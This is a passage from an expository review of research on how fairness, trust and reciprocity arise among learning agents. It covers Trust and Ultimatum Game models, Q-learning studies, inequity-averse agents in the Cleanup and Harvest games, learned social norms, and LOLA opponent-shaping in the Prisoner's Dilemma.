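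If players know nothing about each other, trust disappears. Investing pays when most trustees return money. But when most players invest, trustees who keep all 30 dollars earn more than those who return 15, so keeping the money spreads. Once fewer than two thirds of trustees return anything, investors lose money on average and stop investing. After that, willingness to return money no longer affects a trustee's earnings, because nobody receives an investment.

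In the Trust Game, reputation can lead players who normally don't invest to invest in a trustee known to return money, and players who normally invest to hold back from one known to keep it. If only the first effect is substantial, the population cycles. Trust attracts trustees who keep the money, and they drive out investment. A good reputation then becomes valuable because it attracts the few investments still on offer, and trust returns.

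The second effect can stop the cycle. When everyone invests, a trustee earns 15 dollars per game by returning money and 30 by keeping it, but the 30 comes only from investors who don't know the trustee's record. Returning the money therefore earns more if over half of investors know the record and hold back. Above that level, trust takes over from any starting mixture of the four strategies.

Trust needs much better information than fair offers do, but with that information it prevails from any initial mix of strategies, while fair offers need a favourable start or a lucky disturbance. Trust is also harder to get started, because investors seldom send money by mistake, so an honest trustee in a population without trust has little chance to show its honesty. In the Ultimatum Game, a mistaken low offer can reveal a tough responder.

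### Learning by trial and error

In these models, strategies spread because successful players have more offspring or others copy them. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead studied two players who learn only from their own rewards. The players used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation.

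The two players take turns as proposer and responder, and each has one table for each role. A proposer can offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and a responder can choose any of the same three amounts as its threshold. The situation, or state, is the offer and the threshold from the previous round, so each table has nine rows, with a column for each of the three actions. In 99 per cent of rounds a player takes the action with the highest value in the current row, and otherwise it picks one at random. It then updates the value of the action it took:

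new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state).

The learning rate α determines how fast the player forgets. At α = 0.9, each new experience replaces nine tenths of the old estimate. The discount factor γ is the weight on future reward, like the continuation probability δ in a repeated game.

In the first phase, the players drop the choices that lead to failed deals or poor rewards. At the start both choose at random, so a responder with a threshold of 0.8 gets a deal in only a third of rounds and earns 0.27 on average, compared with 0.43 for a threshold of 0.5 and 0.53 for 0.3. Responders soon abandon the 0.8 threshold. Offers of 0.8 always succeed, but they leave the proposer with only 0.2, so they disappear too. After about 60,000 rounds nearly all offers succeed, and three combinations of offer and threshold remain: 0.5 with 0.5, 0.3 with 0.3, and 0.5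 with 0.3.

In the second phase, the last of these combinations ends when the proposer discovers that it can offer 0.3. The responder then sometimes tries a threshold of 0.5. If the proposer reacts by offering 0.5, the fair split rewards both players in every later round, and they stick to it. Otherwise, the responder goes back to accepting 0.3, and that split becomes permanent.

The results were much the same with fixed roles, which makes it easy to work out when holding out is worthwhile. A responder who goes on accepting 0.3 earns 0.3/(1 − γ) in total. One who refuses once and gets 0.5 from then on earns 0.5γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better when

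0.5γ > 0.3, which means γ > 0.6.

In the simulations, fair and low splits were about equally common at γ = 0.6 with a small α. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, players chose the fair options about 85 per cent of the time. With γ at 0.1, responders had no reason to give up 0.3 now for more later, and low offers prevailed. With α at 0.9 and γ still high, fair splits became unstable because the players overwrote what they had learned before they could use it.

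The size of the low offer also matters. When it was 0.1 instead of 0.3, nearly all play was fair. At 0.45, fair and low choices were about equally common. Zheng and colleagues see a similarity to human behaviour, since people also refuse very low offers more often. The similarity is weaker at 0.45, an offer that people generally accept but about half of these responders would have refused.

### Is no outside factor needed?

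Zheng and colleagues conclude that the players' own pursuit of reward is enough to explain fairness, without outside factors such as reputation. Their players do lack any preference for fairness and don't copy anyone, but the result depends largely on two conditions included in the model.

First, the same two players meet up to 100 million times. A responder who refuses an offer loses 0.3 and benefits from refusing only through the same proposer's later offers. Nowak and colleagues had already compared a repeated Ultimatum Game to haggling over a price, and noted that repetition makes fair splits more likely.

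The second condition is that the proposer knows the responder's last threshold. A real proposer wouldn't know this, because a responder who accepts 0.5 doesn't reveal whether it would also have accepted 0.3. In the model, the proposer learns to offer 0.5 to a responder who has just insisted on it and 0.3 to one who hasn't. The same information made fair offers evolve in Nowak and colleagues' simulations, but here it is always available and accurate.

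Some of the same researchers later tested this condition. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of simulations in which the proposer sees only its own last offer. When payoff was both players' only objective, fairness disappeared completely and they settled on the low offer. The players pursued reward just as before, so pursuing reward is not enough by itself to produce fairness.

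The test was harsh, though, because the proposer's state did not record whether its last offer had been refused, which a real proposer would know. It could learn from a refusal only through the lost reward. An intermediate test, with a proposer that remembers refusals but cannot see thresholds, would be closer to real bargaining and would show how much information proposers need to make fair offers.

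In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim that outside factors are unnecessary. But they concede that the choice of state strongly affects what learners do, that other learning models may reproduce the same patterns, and that experiments with people have not yet directly confirmed the basic principles.

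### Learning to trust

The group's work on trust has the same strengths and weaknesses. In *Decoding trust* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), two Q-learners take turns as investor and trustee. The investor can send its whole endowment of 1, which becomes 3, and the trustee can return half or nothing. Trust again develops only when the learners forget slowly and give future reward a high weight.

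With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, trustees first learn that keeping the money pays, and investors stop investing. After about 100 rounds, trustees start to favour returning the money, because keeping it earns them nothing when none arrives. Investors respond after a delay, and each side's change of behaviour then rewards the other's. In the end, trustees nearly always return half, while investors invest after a return and hold back after a betrayal, a form of direct reciprocity that they learned without being programmed to.

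Trust falls steadily as random mistakes become more common. In a ring of 50 players, each dealing with two neighbours, about 70 per cent of play was trusting and trustworthy, but a player's trust in one neighbour did not extend to the other. This kind of learning therefore does not help solve the problem of trust between strangers that De Silva and Sigmund studied.

The model also makes it easier for trust to recover than it would be in a real Trust Game. The trustee chooses whether to return money even in rounds when the investor sends none, and the investor sees that choice. Investors can therefore learn to trust a reformed trustee again before sending it any money. In a real game, an investor who sends nothing doesn't find out whether the trustee would have returned any.

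Zheng and colleagues varied the share that a trustworthy trustee returns. Investors needed a return of at least a third, their break-even point. Trustworthy behaviour largely disappeared when trustees had to return more than about 80 per cent, and it was most common when they could keep at least half. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a desire for a fair division.

The players' own interest offers a simpler explanation. A trustee who keeps the money gains 3 now and misses the next investment, after which the investor trusts it again. One who returns a share ω earns 3(1 − ω) in both rounds. Returning is at least as good when

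(1 − ω)(1 + γ) ≥ 1.

At γ = 0.9 this means returning at most about 47 per cent, close to the threshold of one half found in the simulations. A player with no interest in fairness would behave the same way.

### Adding a preference for equality

Zhang and colleagues also built a preference for fairness into their Ultimatum Game learners. Each player has a second table that tracks a fairness reward, which both players receive whenever their payoffs are equal. To choose an action, a player takes a weighted average of the values in its two tables. A player with a fairness weight of 0 seeks only to maximise its own payoff, while one with a weight of 1 seeks only equal payoffs.

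Here the proposer could again see the responder's last threshold. As the weight increased, the share of offers at 0.5 rose from about 85 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. More surprisingly, with a fairness reward of 0.2, most responders insisted on 0.5 when the weight was 0.2, would accept 0.3 when it was 0.5, and insisted on 0.5 again when it was 0.8.

Comparing the immediate rewards helps to explain this. If the responder refuses an offer, both players get nothing, which counts as equal and earns the fairness reward of 0.2. With equal weights on payoff and fairness, accepting an offer of 0.3 is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and refusing it is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the responder prefers to accept. With a fairness weight of 0.8, accepting is worth 0.06 and refusing is worth 0.16, so the responder prefers to refuse. The preference switches at a fairness weight of 0.6.

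At a weight of 0.2, accepting is also better in the short run, but proposers are still tempted to offer less, so responders need a high threshold to keep offers up. At a weight of 0.5, proposers offer half because they want equality themselves, and the only low offers are accidental, so insisting on half no longer serves a purpose. Zhang and colleagues call these responders "forgiving". Accepting low offers does not mean they care less about fairness than the responders who insist on half at the lowest weight.

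A responder's preference for equality can also produce fair splits when proposers have little information. In the simulations where proposers saw only their own last offer and cared only about payoff, fair splits returned once the responder gave enough weight to fairness. Such a responder refuses low offers because they are unfair, whether or not refusing will influence anyone. The proposer doesn't need to know the responder's threshold, because it can learn from its own rewards that low offers fail.

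### An early attempt to build in human fairness

de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, had a more practical reason for giving agents such a preference. They argued that software which bargains with people or on their behalf will disappoint them if it is purely selfish. Their agents subtract 0.6 points for every point by which they are behind and 0.3 for every point by which they are ahead. This makes responders refuse anything below about 27 out of 100, a threshold that follows from the strength of their dislike of being behind.

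The proposer learns by repeatedly comparing its current demand with a random variation of it and moving towards whichever brings more satisfaction. De Jong and colleagues ran each version of the two-player game 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds per run.

| Points lost per point ahead | Can the responder refuse? | Proposer keeps | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 72.3 | 27.7 |
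| 0.7 | No | 50.1 | 49.9 |

A proposer with the weaker dislike of being ahead gives money away only because the responder might refuse, while one with the stronger dislike shares equally even without that threat. The stronger dislike subtracts 0.7 points for every point the proposer is ahead. Each extra point it takes increases its lead by two, so it gains one point but loses 1.4.

De Jong and colleagues describe the results as human-like, but people offer about 40 per cent on average, well above 27.7 per cent. The responder's rule was also fixed in advance, so only the proposer learned, and the agents never had to discover that refusing a low offer could be worthwhile.

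In a three-player version, the first two players each take a share and the third gets what is left. The first two learned to take 41 each and leave 18, slightly more than the 15.8 the third needed to accept. The first player could have taken about 64 without provoking a refusal. De Jong and colleagues explain that the first two were raising their demands at the same time, and once the third was close to refusing, neither could take more unless the other took less. The first two took equal shares because they learned at the same speed, and a first player who learned faster might have taken much more.

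## Learning agents built to dislike unequal rewards

De Jong and colleagues based their bargaining agents' dislike of inequality on the work of the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who wanted to explain why people share generously in some experiments and behave selfishly in others. Researchers at DeepMind later gave the same preference to agents that learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds, where cooperating takes a long series of moves rather than a single choice.

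### The Fehr–Schmidt utility function

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, assume that a player with payoff x, facing a partner with payoff y, maximises

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The program subtracts α from a player's reward for each point by which the player is behind, and β for each point by which it is ahead. Economists often call these weights envy and guilt. In a larger group, the player compares itself with each of the others and averages the penalties. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α. They also assume that β is less than 1, because a player with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce its lead.

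In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and is 5 points ahead, which is worth 5 − 5β. Cooperating earns 3 with no gap. Cooperation is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5 − 5β, which means β ≥ 0.4.

If the partner defects, a player who cooperates earns nothing and ends up 5 points behind, for a utility of −5α, while a player who defects gets a utility of 1. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium however strong the two preferences are. The table shows the utilities for two players with α = 1 and β = 0.6.

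| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, −5 | 1, 1 |

Each player now wants to do whatever the other does. Row should cooperate only if it thinks Column will cooperate with a probability of at least 6/7. Without envy, a probability of one half would be enough, so envy makes it harder to start cooperating. If only one player has a β above 0.4, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Moving in turn removes this difficulty. Fehr and Schmidt point out that even a selfish first mover will cooperate with a second mover who has enough guilt, because the second mover will copy the first mover's choice.

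In the Ultimatum Game, a responder who accepts a share s below one half of the sum is behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s), and refusing is worth nothing, so the responder refuses any share below

α/(1 + 2α).

The responder's threshold is one quarter of the total when α is 0.5, one third when α is 1 and four ninths when α is 4, but it never reaches one half. The threat to refuse is now credible, because a responder with an α of 1 prefers nothing to an offer of 2 dollars out of 10. A proposer with a β above 0.5 offers half whatever the threshold, while one with a lower β offers only the threshold, if it knows what that is.

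*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of these weights from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. Someone with those values would refuse offers below about 24 per cent of the total and would defect against a cooperator at the payoffs above. But people differ widely, and in Fehr and Schmidt's rough distribution 40 per cent of people have a β of 0.6 and 30 per cent have a β of zero.

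### How many fair players a group needs

Guilt and envy have very different effects in groups. Suppose four players can each pay into a common fund, and every dollar paid in returns 50 cents to each of them, so paying a dollar costs the payer 50 cents but earns the group a dollar overall. A player whose weight on guilt, β, is below 0.5 never pays. Fehr and Schmidt prove that with even one such player, the only equilibrium is for nobody to pay, because the others would fall too far behind the free-rider if they paid.

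The result changes if players can see who contributed and then spend money to punish. A single player with enough guilt and envy can then sustain full contributions, because this player would rather pay to punish a free-rider than earn less than one. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, roughly 80 per cent of people contributed everything in the final round when they could punish, while most of the same people contributed close to nothing when they could not.

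### Cleanup and Harvest

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tested a dislike of unequal rewards in two video-game-like worlds. Five agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Each agent sees only the area around it and trains its own neural network by reinforcement learning. The map resets after each episode of 1,000 steps.

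In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a separate river. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and stop growing once it covers 40 per cent of the river. Each episode starts with the river too dirty for any apples to grow, so no agent can eat until at least one cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent that cleans is away from the field while the others eat.

In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. The chance of regrowth per step is 5 per cent with three or more apples nearby, 2 per cent with two and 0.5 per cent with one. An agent that takes the last apples in a patch therefore destroys it for everyone. Agents cooperate by holding back from picking apples, rather than by doing work as in Cleanup.

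In both games an agent can also fine another agent by firing a beam at it. If the beam hits, the target loses 50 points and the agent that fired it loses 1.

Hughes and colleagues checked that Cleanup is a social dilemma by training free-riders, which were unable to clean, and cooperators, which received a small reward for the group's success. Everyone did better when all cooperated than when all were free-riders, but an agent with four cooperating partners earned more as a free-rider. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found the same pattern of incentives among human players.

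The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares final payoffs, but these agents earn their apples at different moments. An agent that ate an apple one step ago is not really richer than one that is about to eat. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total that fades over time,

new total = γλ × old total + latest reward,

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a second rate of decay. At every step, each agent sees all the running totals and pays the penalties for envy and guilt on the differences.

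The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β is far below the human average, but the penalty applies again at every step until the agent's lead fades. If γλ were 0.975, for example, one apple would add 40 to the running totals summed over time, so being one apple ahead of everyone would reduce the agent's reward by about 2 points in total.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Ordinary self-interested learners failed in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with guilt did much better. Two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group ate many more apples. Envy did not help in Cleanup. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly even when all five agents had it, while envy helped a lot even when only one agent had it.

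Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what agents can learn from each penalty. In Cleanup, an agent with guilt that has eaten more than the others can quickly reduce its lead by cleaning, because this grows apples for them. An envious agent can fine the free-riders, but they do not learn from the fine that they should clean. In Harvest, an agent can learn from a fine because it arrives while the agent is taking too much. Guilt is a poor learning signal there because an agent's lead depends heavily on where apples happen to be.

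A calculation in the paper's appendix also shows why guilt makes an agent cooperate only if enough others already do. In the short run, defecting in these games benefits the defector without yet hurting anyone, so its gain equals its lead over a cooperator. If a share q of a large group cooperates, guilt reduces a defector's reward by βq times that gain. The defector would therefore do better by cooperating only if βq is greater than 1. If repeated penalties give β an effective weight of 2, more than half of the group must already be cooperating.

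Fewer agents need to be envious for the group to cooperate, but each successful fine removes 51 points from the group's total, the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues describe the resulting cooperation in Harvest as grossly inefficient because the group loses a huge part of its earnings to fines.

### The test with delayed penalties

Hughes and colleagues think that a dislike of unequal rewards helps mainly with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action caused a later reward. An agent that overharvests gets its apples immediately, but the patch dies hundreds of steps later. Guilt and envy give agents an earlier signal, because their rewards become unequal as soon as one of them takes too much.

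To test this, they delivered the penalties late. Guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and envious agents in Harvest no longer policed the others effectively. A delay only slightly changes the total penalty for a given course of behaviour, so raising the total penalty for selfishness is not enough. The penalty has to come at the right time for the agents to learn from it. But the test does not show that the agents learned anything about the distant consequences of their behaviour. They may have learned only to avoid an immediate penalty that happened to discourage selfishness.

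### Who would install the preference?

Agents with guilt are easy to exploit. If four of them keep the river clean, a fifth agent without guilt can stay in the field and eat. Hughes and colleagues concede this, citing as evidence that everyone in the group needs to have guilt. An owner who removed the guilt from one agent would get more apples for as long as the others kept cleaning. Envious agents offer some protection, but an agent that polices the others gives up reward to fine them, while everybody benefits from the healthier orchard. Its owner therefore also has a reason to remove its envy.

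This problem doesn't arise for a company that controls all the agents in a system, or for a researcher who only wants to model people. But when agents have different owners, a dislike of unequal rewards would have to survive selection. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether evolution would produce it among learning agents.

A more basic objection is that changing the reward alters the dilemma instead of solving it, so cooperation among agents with guilt or envy is weak evidence of how self-interested agents could cooperate. One reply is that the agents can still settle into a bad equilibrium, so the new preference does not guarantee success. Another is that Hughes and colleagues measure success in apples and fines, without counting guilt or envy, so the improvement is real in terms of the original game.

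These replies justify the method as a way to design cooperative groups, but they do not help an owner who cares only about apples decide what to install. Some self-interested learners learn to cooperate without any change to their rewards, by accounting for how their partners learn.

### Reciprocity as something to learn

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) addressed exploitation by changing the rewards of only some agents. One agent, the innovator, is rewarded only for its own apples. The others, called imitators, also lose reward when they are nicer or less nice than the innovator has recently been. This adapts tit-for-tat to games with no single "cooperate" move.

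Niceness is hard to measure. In one version, Eccles and colleagues wrote the measure by hand, for example by counting how much waste an agent had cleaned. In the other, each imitator learned to predict its own future reward from what the innovator was doing. An action counted as nice if it raised that prediction above what the imitator would otherwise have expected. The imitator then applied the same measure to its own actions, as if it were in the innovator's place. It needed to see the innovator's situation and actions, but not anyone else's reward.

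In Coins, a simpler two-player game, a player earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is of their colour. The learned niceness of taking a coin of the other player's colour was −0.35 on average, while that of taking one's own was almost exactly zero.

With one innovator and four imitators, both versions greatly increased cleaning and total reward in Cleanup. The innovator periodically went to the river, and the imitators joined it there. In Harvest, the average time at which selfish agents ate an apple was only a tenth of the way through the episode, compared with halfway if they had eaten at a steady rate. Groups with imitators learned to make the apples last longer.

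The innovator cooperated because its partners made cooperation worthwhile. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of a trained innovator together without imitators and let them keep learning, cleaning and total reward quickly fell. Imitators that learned to copy the innovator's general behaviour but not its niceness did no better than selfish agents. An innovator can learn to cooperate only if its partners respond within the same episode.

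So a selfish agent can't exploit these reciprocators as easily as it can exploit agents with guilt. But the experiments gave the innovator unusual influence, since four agents were following it. If there were several selfish agents, each would probably have less effect on the group and less reason to cooperate. The learned measure also works only if both sides have the same actions and payoffs. In Coins, neither version matched an earlier program that planned ahead and switched between full cooperation and full defection. Eccles and colleagues think the earlier program's responses were clearer, a property Axelrod admired in tit-for-tat.

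### Learning what the group punishes

To reciprocate, an agent needs a standard for what counts as nice. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let a group of agents develop this standard themselves. The agents can punish each other with a beam, and all of them receive a record of who had the chance to punish whom, what the situation looked like and whether they did. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees. The agent receives a bonus for punishing when the classifier predicts disapproval and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it doesn't.

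Vinitsky and colleagues used two games in which agents must agree on how to cooperate as well as do the work. In one, berries grow faster the more of them are the same colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and planting takes time away from eating. The other is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of waste, where apples grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning one of them.

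Agents with the classifier were better at settling on one colour or one kind of waste, and they earned more even after subtracting what they lost by being punished. The number of punishments was about the same in the berry game and higher in Cleanup, so the improvement came from punishing different behaviour. An agent's colour showed what work it had done recently, which made free-riders much easier to spot than they would be in most real settings.

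The agents magnify whatever pattern of punishment arises early, even a bad one. Some groups settled on blue berries, though every agent likes red or green at least as much, and punished agents that planted another color. A norm that all the agents enforce can therefore leave them all worse off than another norm would.

The method also depended on freezing the classifier after 50 million steps. When it kept learning, total reward rose sharply and then fell back. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once agents stop doing something punishable, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops classifying it as wrong. Freezing prevents this, but it also makes the classifier harder to correct if circumstances change. Public records mattered less, since agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves still did better than ordinary learners, though not as well as those with the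 full record.

### Rewards that are unequal for good reason

The original preference is based on the assumption that a difference in reward means a difference in behaviour. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption with a version of Harvest in which five agents earn 0.5 points per apple and five earn 1.5. With the Fehr–Schmidt penalties, the low earners fell behind, received heavy penalties and stopped moving. The high earners took the remaining apples.

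Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner serves five extra years for an earlier conviction, whatever happens. If this prisoner defects and the partner cooperates, the defector serves five years and the partner serves three, so comparing their sentences makes the defector look like the victim.

Their solution measures each agent's running total against the lowest and highest values it has reached. An agent at the top of its range scores 1 and one at the bottom scores 0, so the defecting prisoner scores 1 and the cooperating one scores 0. The designer can also give a stronger social preference to agents whose actions affect others more. With these changes, both kinds of agent cooperated in Harvest, and both learned to collect only their own coins in a version of Coins with unequal rewards.

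The correction makes a judgement about fairness by treating two agents as equal when each does equally well by its own standards, even if one earns three times as much per apple. The low earner might reasonably prefer another standard, and agents built with conflicting standards may fail to agree. Demir and colleagues also replaced the global view of rewards with scores that agents pass on when they meet. This suits agents with a limited view, but a self-interested agent would have a reason to report a false score.

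### Estimating rewards nobody can see

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), agents estimate each other's rewards without using reports. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same prediction method to what other agents see and do. The result is an estimate of what it would have earned in their place. If all agents value apples equally, this approximates the others' true rewards. During training, the agents still need access to each other's observations and actions.

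An agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing yet, although apples will soon grow as a result. Mohamed and colleagues therefore added an estimate of future reward to the comparison between agents. In Cleanup with five agents, each agent then ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The most productive group in the experiments shared the apples and the work much less fairly. Its agents saw each other's true rewards and simply valued the others' average gain. They collected 1,530 apples, about 14 per cent more than the first group, but the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing.

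Agents can reach equal returns without being built to dislike inequality. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) changes how agents adjust their behaviour during learning. In Cleanup, four agents ended up with similar returns, even though two started near the waste and two near the apples.

Mohamed and colleagues also retrained the kind of agent that Hughes and colleagues had built, with access to true rewards. In Cleanup, a strong dislike of being ahead made the agents stop eating, so the researchers had to use a weak one. In Harvest with seven agents, the group's average total was −1,935 points per episode, the equivalent of about 38 successful fines and no apples eaten. The learning algorithm and group size differed from those in the 2018 study, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does show that envy combined with a powerful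 punishment can destroy far more reward than it protects.

When two of the five new agents valued apples at 2 points instead of 1, their division was still more even than that of agents with access to true rewards. But none of them took the different values into account, and the two earned about twice the return of the others.

Cooperation based on inequity aversion failed more seriously when each agent could see only its own surroundings. The estimates of current reward were as accurate as before, but the estimates of future reward were misleading, so agents reacted to reward gaps that did not exist. Removing those estimates restored some of the cooperation. Agents continued to cooperate if they valued the others' gains without comparing them with their own and used the estimates only to weight what they learned from each action.

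## Learning agents that shape one another into reciprocity

Some researchers change agents' goals by giving them guilt or envy. Others have each agent maximize only its own reward but change how it learns, so that it accounts for its partner's learning. In this second approach, called co-player shaping, an agent chooses actions for their effect on what another agent will learn.

### Why naive learners tend to defect

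Naive learners, which treat the partner as fixed, do well when the partner's strategy doesn't change. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested Q-learners, and all of them learned the best reply to tit-for-tat. They had more trouble playing against another Q-learner, because each was adapting to a partner that kept changing. Later papers, including *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), cite the study as evidence that naive learners end up always defecting, although the 1996 abstract mentions only difficulties.

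Suppose that when you cooperate, you lose 1 point and your partner gains 2. Your partner cooperates with probability p after you cooperate and with probability q after you defect. Cooperating therefore raises your partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by p − q, which is worth an average of 2(p − q) points to you. In a long game, this outweighs the point you lose only if p − q is more than 1/2. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, that happens one time in eight.

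Most pairs of learners therefore start by learning that defection earns more. As both defect more often, whatever the other has just done, their p and q fall towards zero, and cooperating earns even less. A tit-for-tat player (p = 1, q = 0) would give its partner a reason to cooperate. But a naive learner doesn't move towards tit-for-tat to encourage cooperation, because it ignores how its own strategy affects what its partner learns.

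In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of naive learners in a game where mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection gave each −2. The pairs averaged −1.98.

Starting the learners off as reciprocators doesn't solve the problem. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma once but can predict each other's move, so a strategy can respond to the predicted move much as tit-for-tat responds to the last one. Two naive learners began by cooperating about 95 per cent of the time when they predicted cooperation and about 5 per cent of the time when they predicted defection. Their cooperation started to decay after a few hundred learning steps. An agent facing a near-perfect reciprocator does slightly better by always cooperating, so it gradually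 stops responding to its partner, and the partner then has less reason to cooperate. Nowak's evolving populations lost cooperation in a similar way.

Naive learners sometimes cooperate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that a Q-learner playing against itself can converge on win-stay, lose-shift. In the simulations of *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two Q-learners coordinated when they had a strong memory and gave future rewards a high weight, the same conditions that Zheng and colleagues found for fair offers and trust. Whether naive learners cooperate therefore depends heavily on how the programmer sets them up.

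### How LOLA works

Foerster and colleagues named their alternative LOLA, after the title of their paper. An agent's strategy consists of numbers, such as its probabilities of cooperating in different situations. A naive learner makes the small change to its numbers that would raise its payoff if its partner's strategy stayed the same. A LOLA agent instead considers what its payoff will be after its partner's next learning step.

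Let x be one of the agent's numbers and y one of the partner's, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. Apart from a common step size, the two learning rules are

naive change in x = ∂V₁/∂x

LOLA change in x = ∂V₁/∂x + η × (∂V₁/∂y) × (∂²V₂/∂x∂y).

Here η is the size of the learning step that the agent expects its partner to take. The factor ∂V₁/∂y measures how much the agent gains if y rises. The last factor measures how much raising x would strengthen the partner's incentive to raise y. The added term therefore shifts x in the direction that makes the partner's learning step more beneficial to the agent.

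A simplified version of the game shows why this favours tit-for-tat. Suppose that the partner cooperates in a share y of rounds, regardless of what has happened. The agent cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperates and q after the partner defects. With the same costs and benefits as before, their average payoffs are

V₁ = 2y − py − q(1 − y)

V₂ = 2py + 2q(1 − y) − y.

A naive agent lowers both p and q, because cooperating costs it points in either case. But the partner's payoff changes by 2(p − q) − 1 for each unit increase in y. Raising p makes cooperation more attractive to the partner, and raising q makes it less attractive. The LOLA changes are

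change in p = −y + 2η(2 − p + q)

change in q = −(1 − y) − 2η(2 − p + q).

The second expression is always negative, so the agent becomes less likely to reward defection. The first is positive if η is large enough. For example, when p, q and y are all 1/2, p rises if η is above 1/8. Keeping p at 1 once the partner always cooperates requires η above 1/2, because the agent then always has an incentive to defect. An agent with a very small η is effectively a naive learner.

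### LOLA in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a payoff of −1.06, close to full cooperation. Foerster and colleagues reported tit-for-tat rates of 81 per cent for LOLA agents and 20.8 per cent for naive learners, but the payoffs are easier to interpret. Naive learners averaged −1.98, which would be very unlikely if a fifth of the pairs had been cooperating.

Foerster and colleagues also matched the two kinds of learner against each other. The table shows the row player's average payoff.

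| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An owner does better by choosing LOLA whichever method the partner uses, whereas an owner can gain by removing guilt from an agent. When a LOLA agent plays a naive learner, both do better than under mutual defection, but the LOLA agent gains 0.72 points a round and the naive learner only 0.46.

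An agent that expected its partner to use LOLA and tried to exploit this earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than it would have earned by using ordinary LOLA. Foerster and colleagues concluded that agents had no incentive to enter an arms race of ever more elaborate predictions. But they tested only exploiters that improve their strategy in small steps, and expected that a wider search might find ways to exploit LOLA.

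These agents had direct access to the numbers in each other's strategies, which a competitor would be unlikely to provide. In the game Coins, taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points. LOLA agents with direct access picked up coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. When they had to infer the partner's strategy from its behaviour, the figure fell to about 60 per cent. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

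### Wrong guesses about the partner

Hutter varied η from 0.1 to 100 while the partner's real step size stayed at 1. With a very small η, the agents defected like naive learners. With an η of about 3, they almost always cooperated and averaged 29.8 points, where full cooperation gives 30. Two agents with an η of 30 averaged only 23.9.

The results were worse in chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. Each earns 30 if both give way and −30 if neither does. If only one gives way, that player earns nothing and the other earns 40. An agent with an η of 3 averaged 33 points, while its opponent, with an η of 1, averaged 9.8. When both agents used a large η and the simplified formula above, each predicted that its refusal would make the other give way, so both could refuse and earn −30. Two LOLA agents may therefore steer each other towards different agreements.

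Shaping can also teach a responder to refuse unfair offers, even if it has no dislike of inequality. In Hutter's version of the Ultimatum Game, the proposer offers either 5 dollars out of 10 or only 2, and the responder always accepts 5. Offering 5 earns the proposer more on average if the responder accepts 2 less than five eighths of the time. A naive responder always becomes more willing to accept 2 dollars. A LOLA responder with a large enough η sometimes becomes less willing, because it takes into account that its refusals will teach the proposer to offer more.

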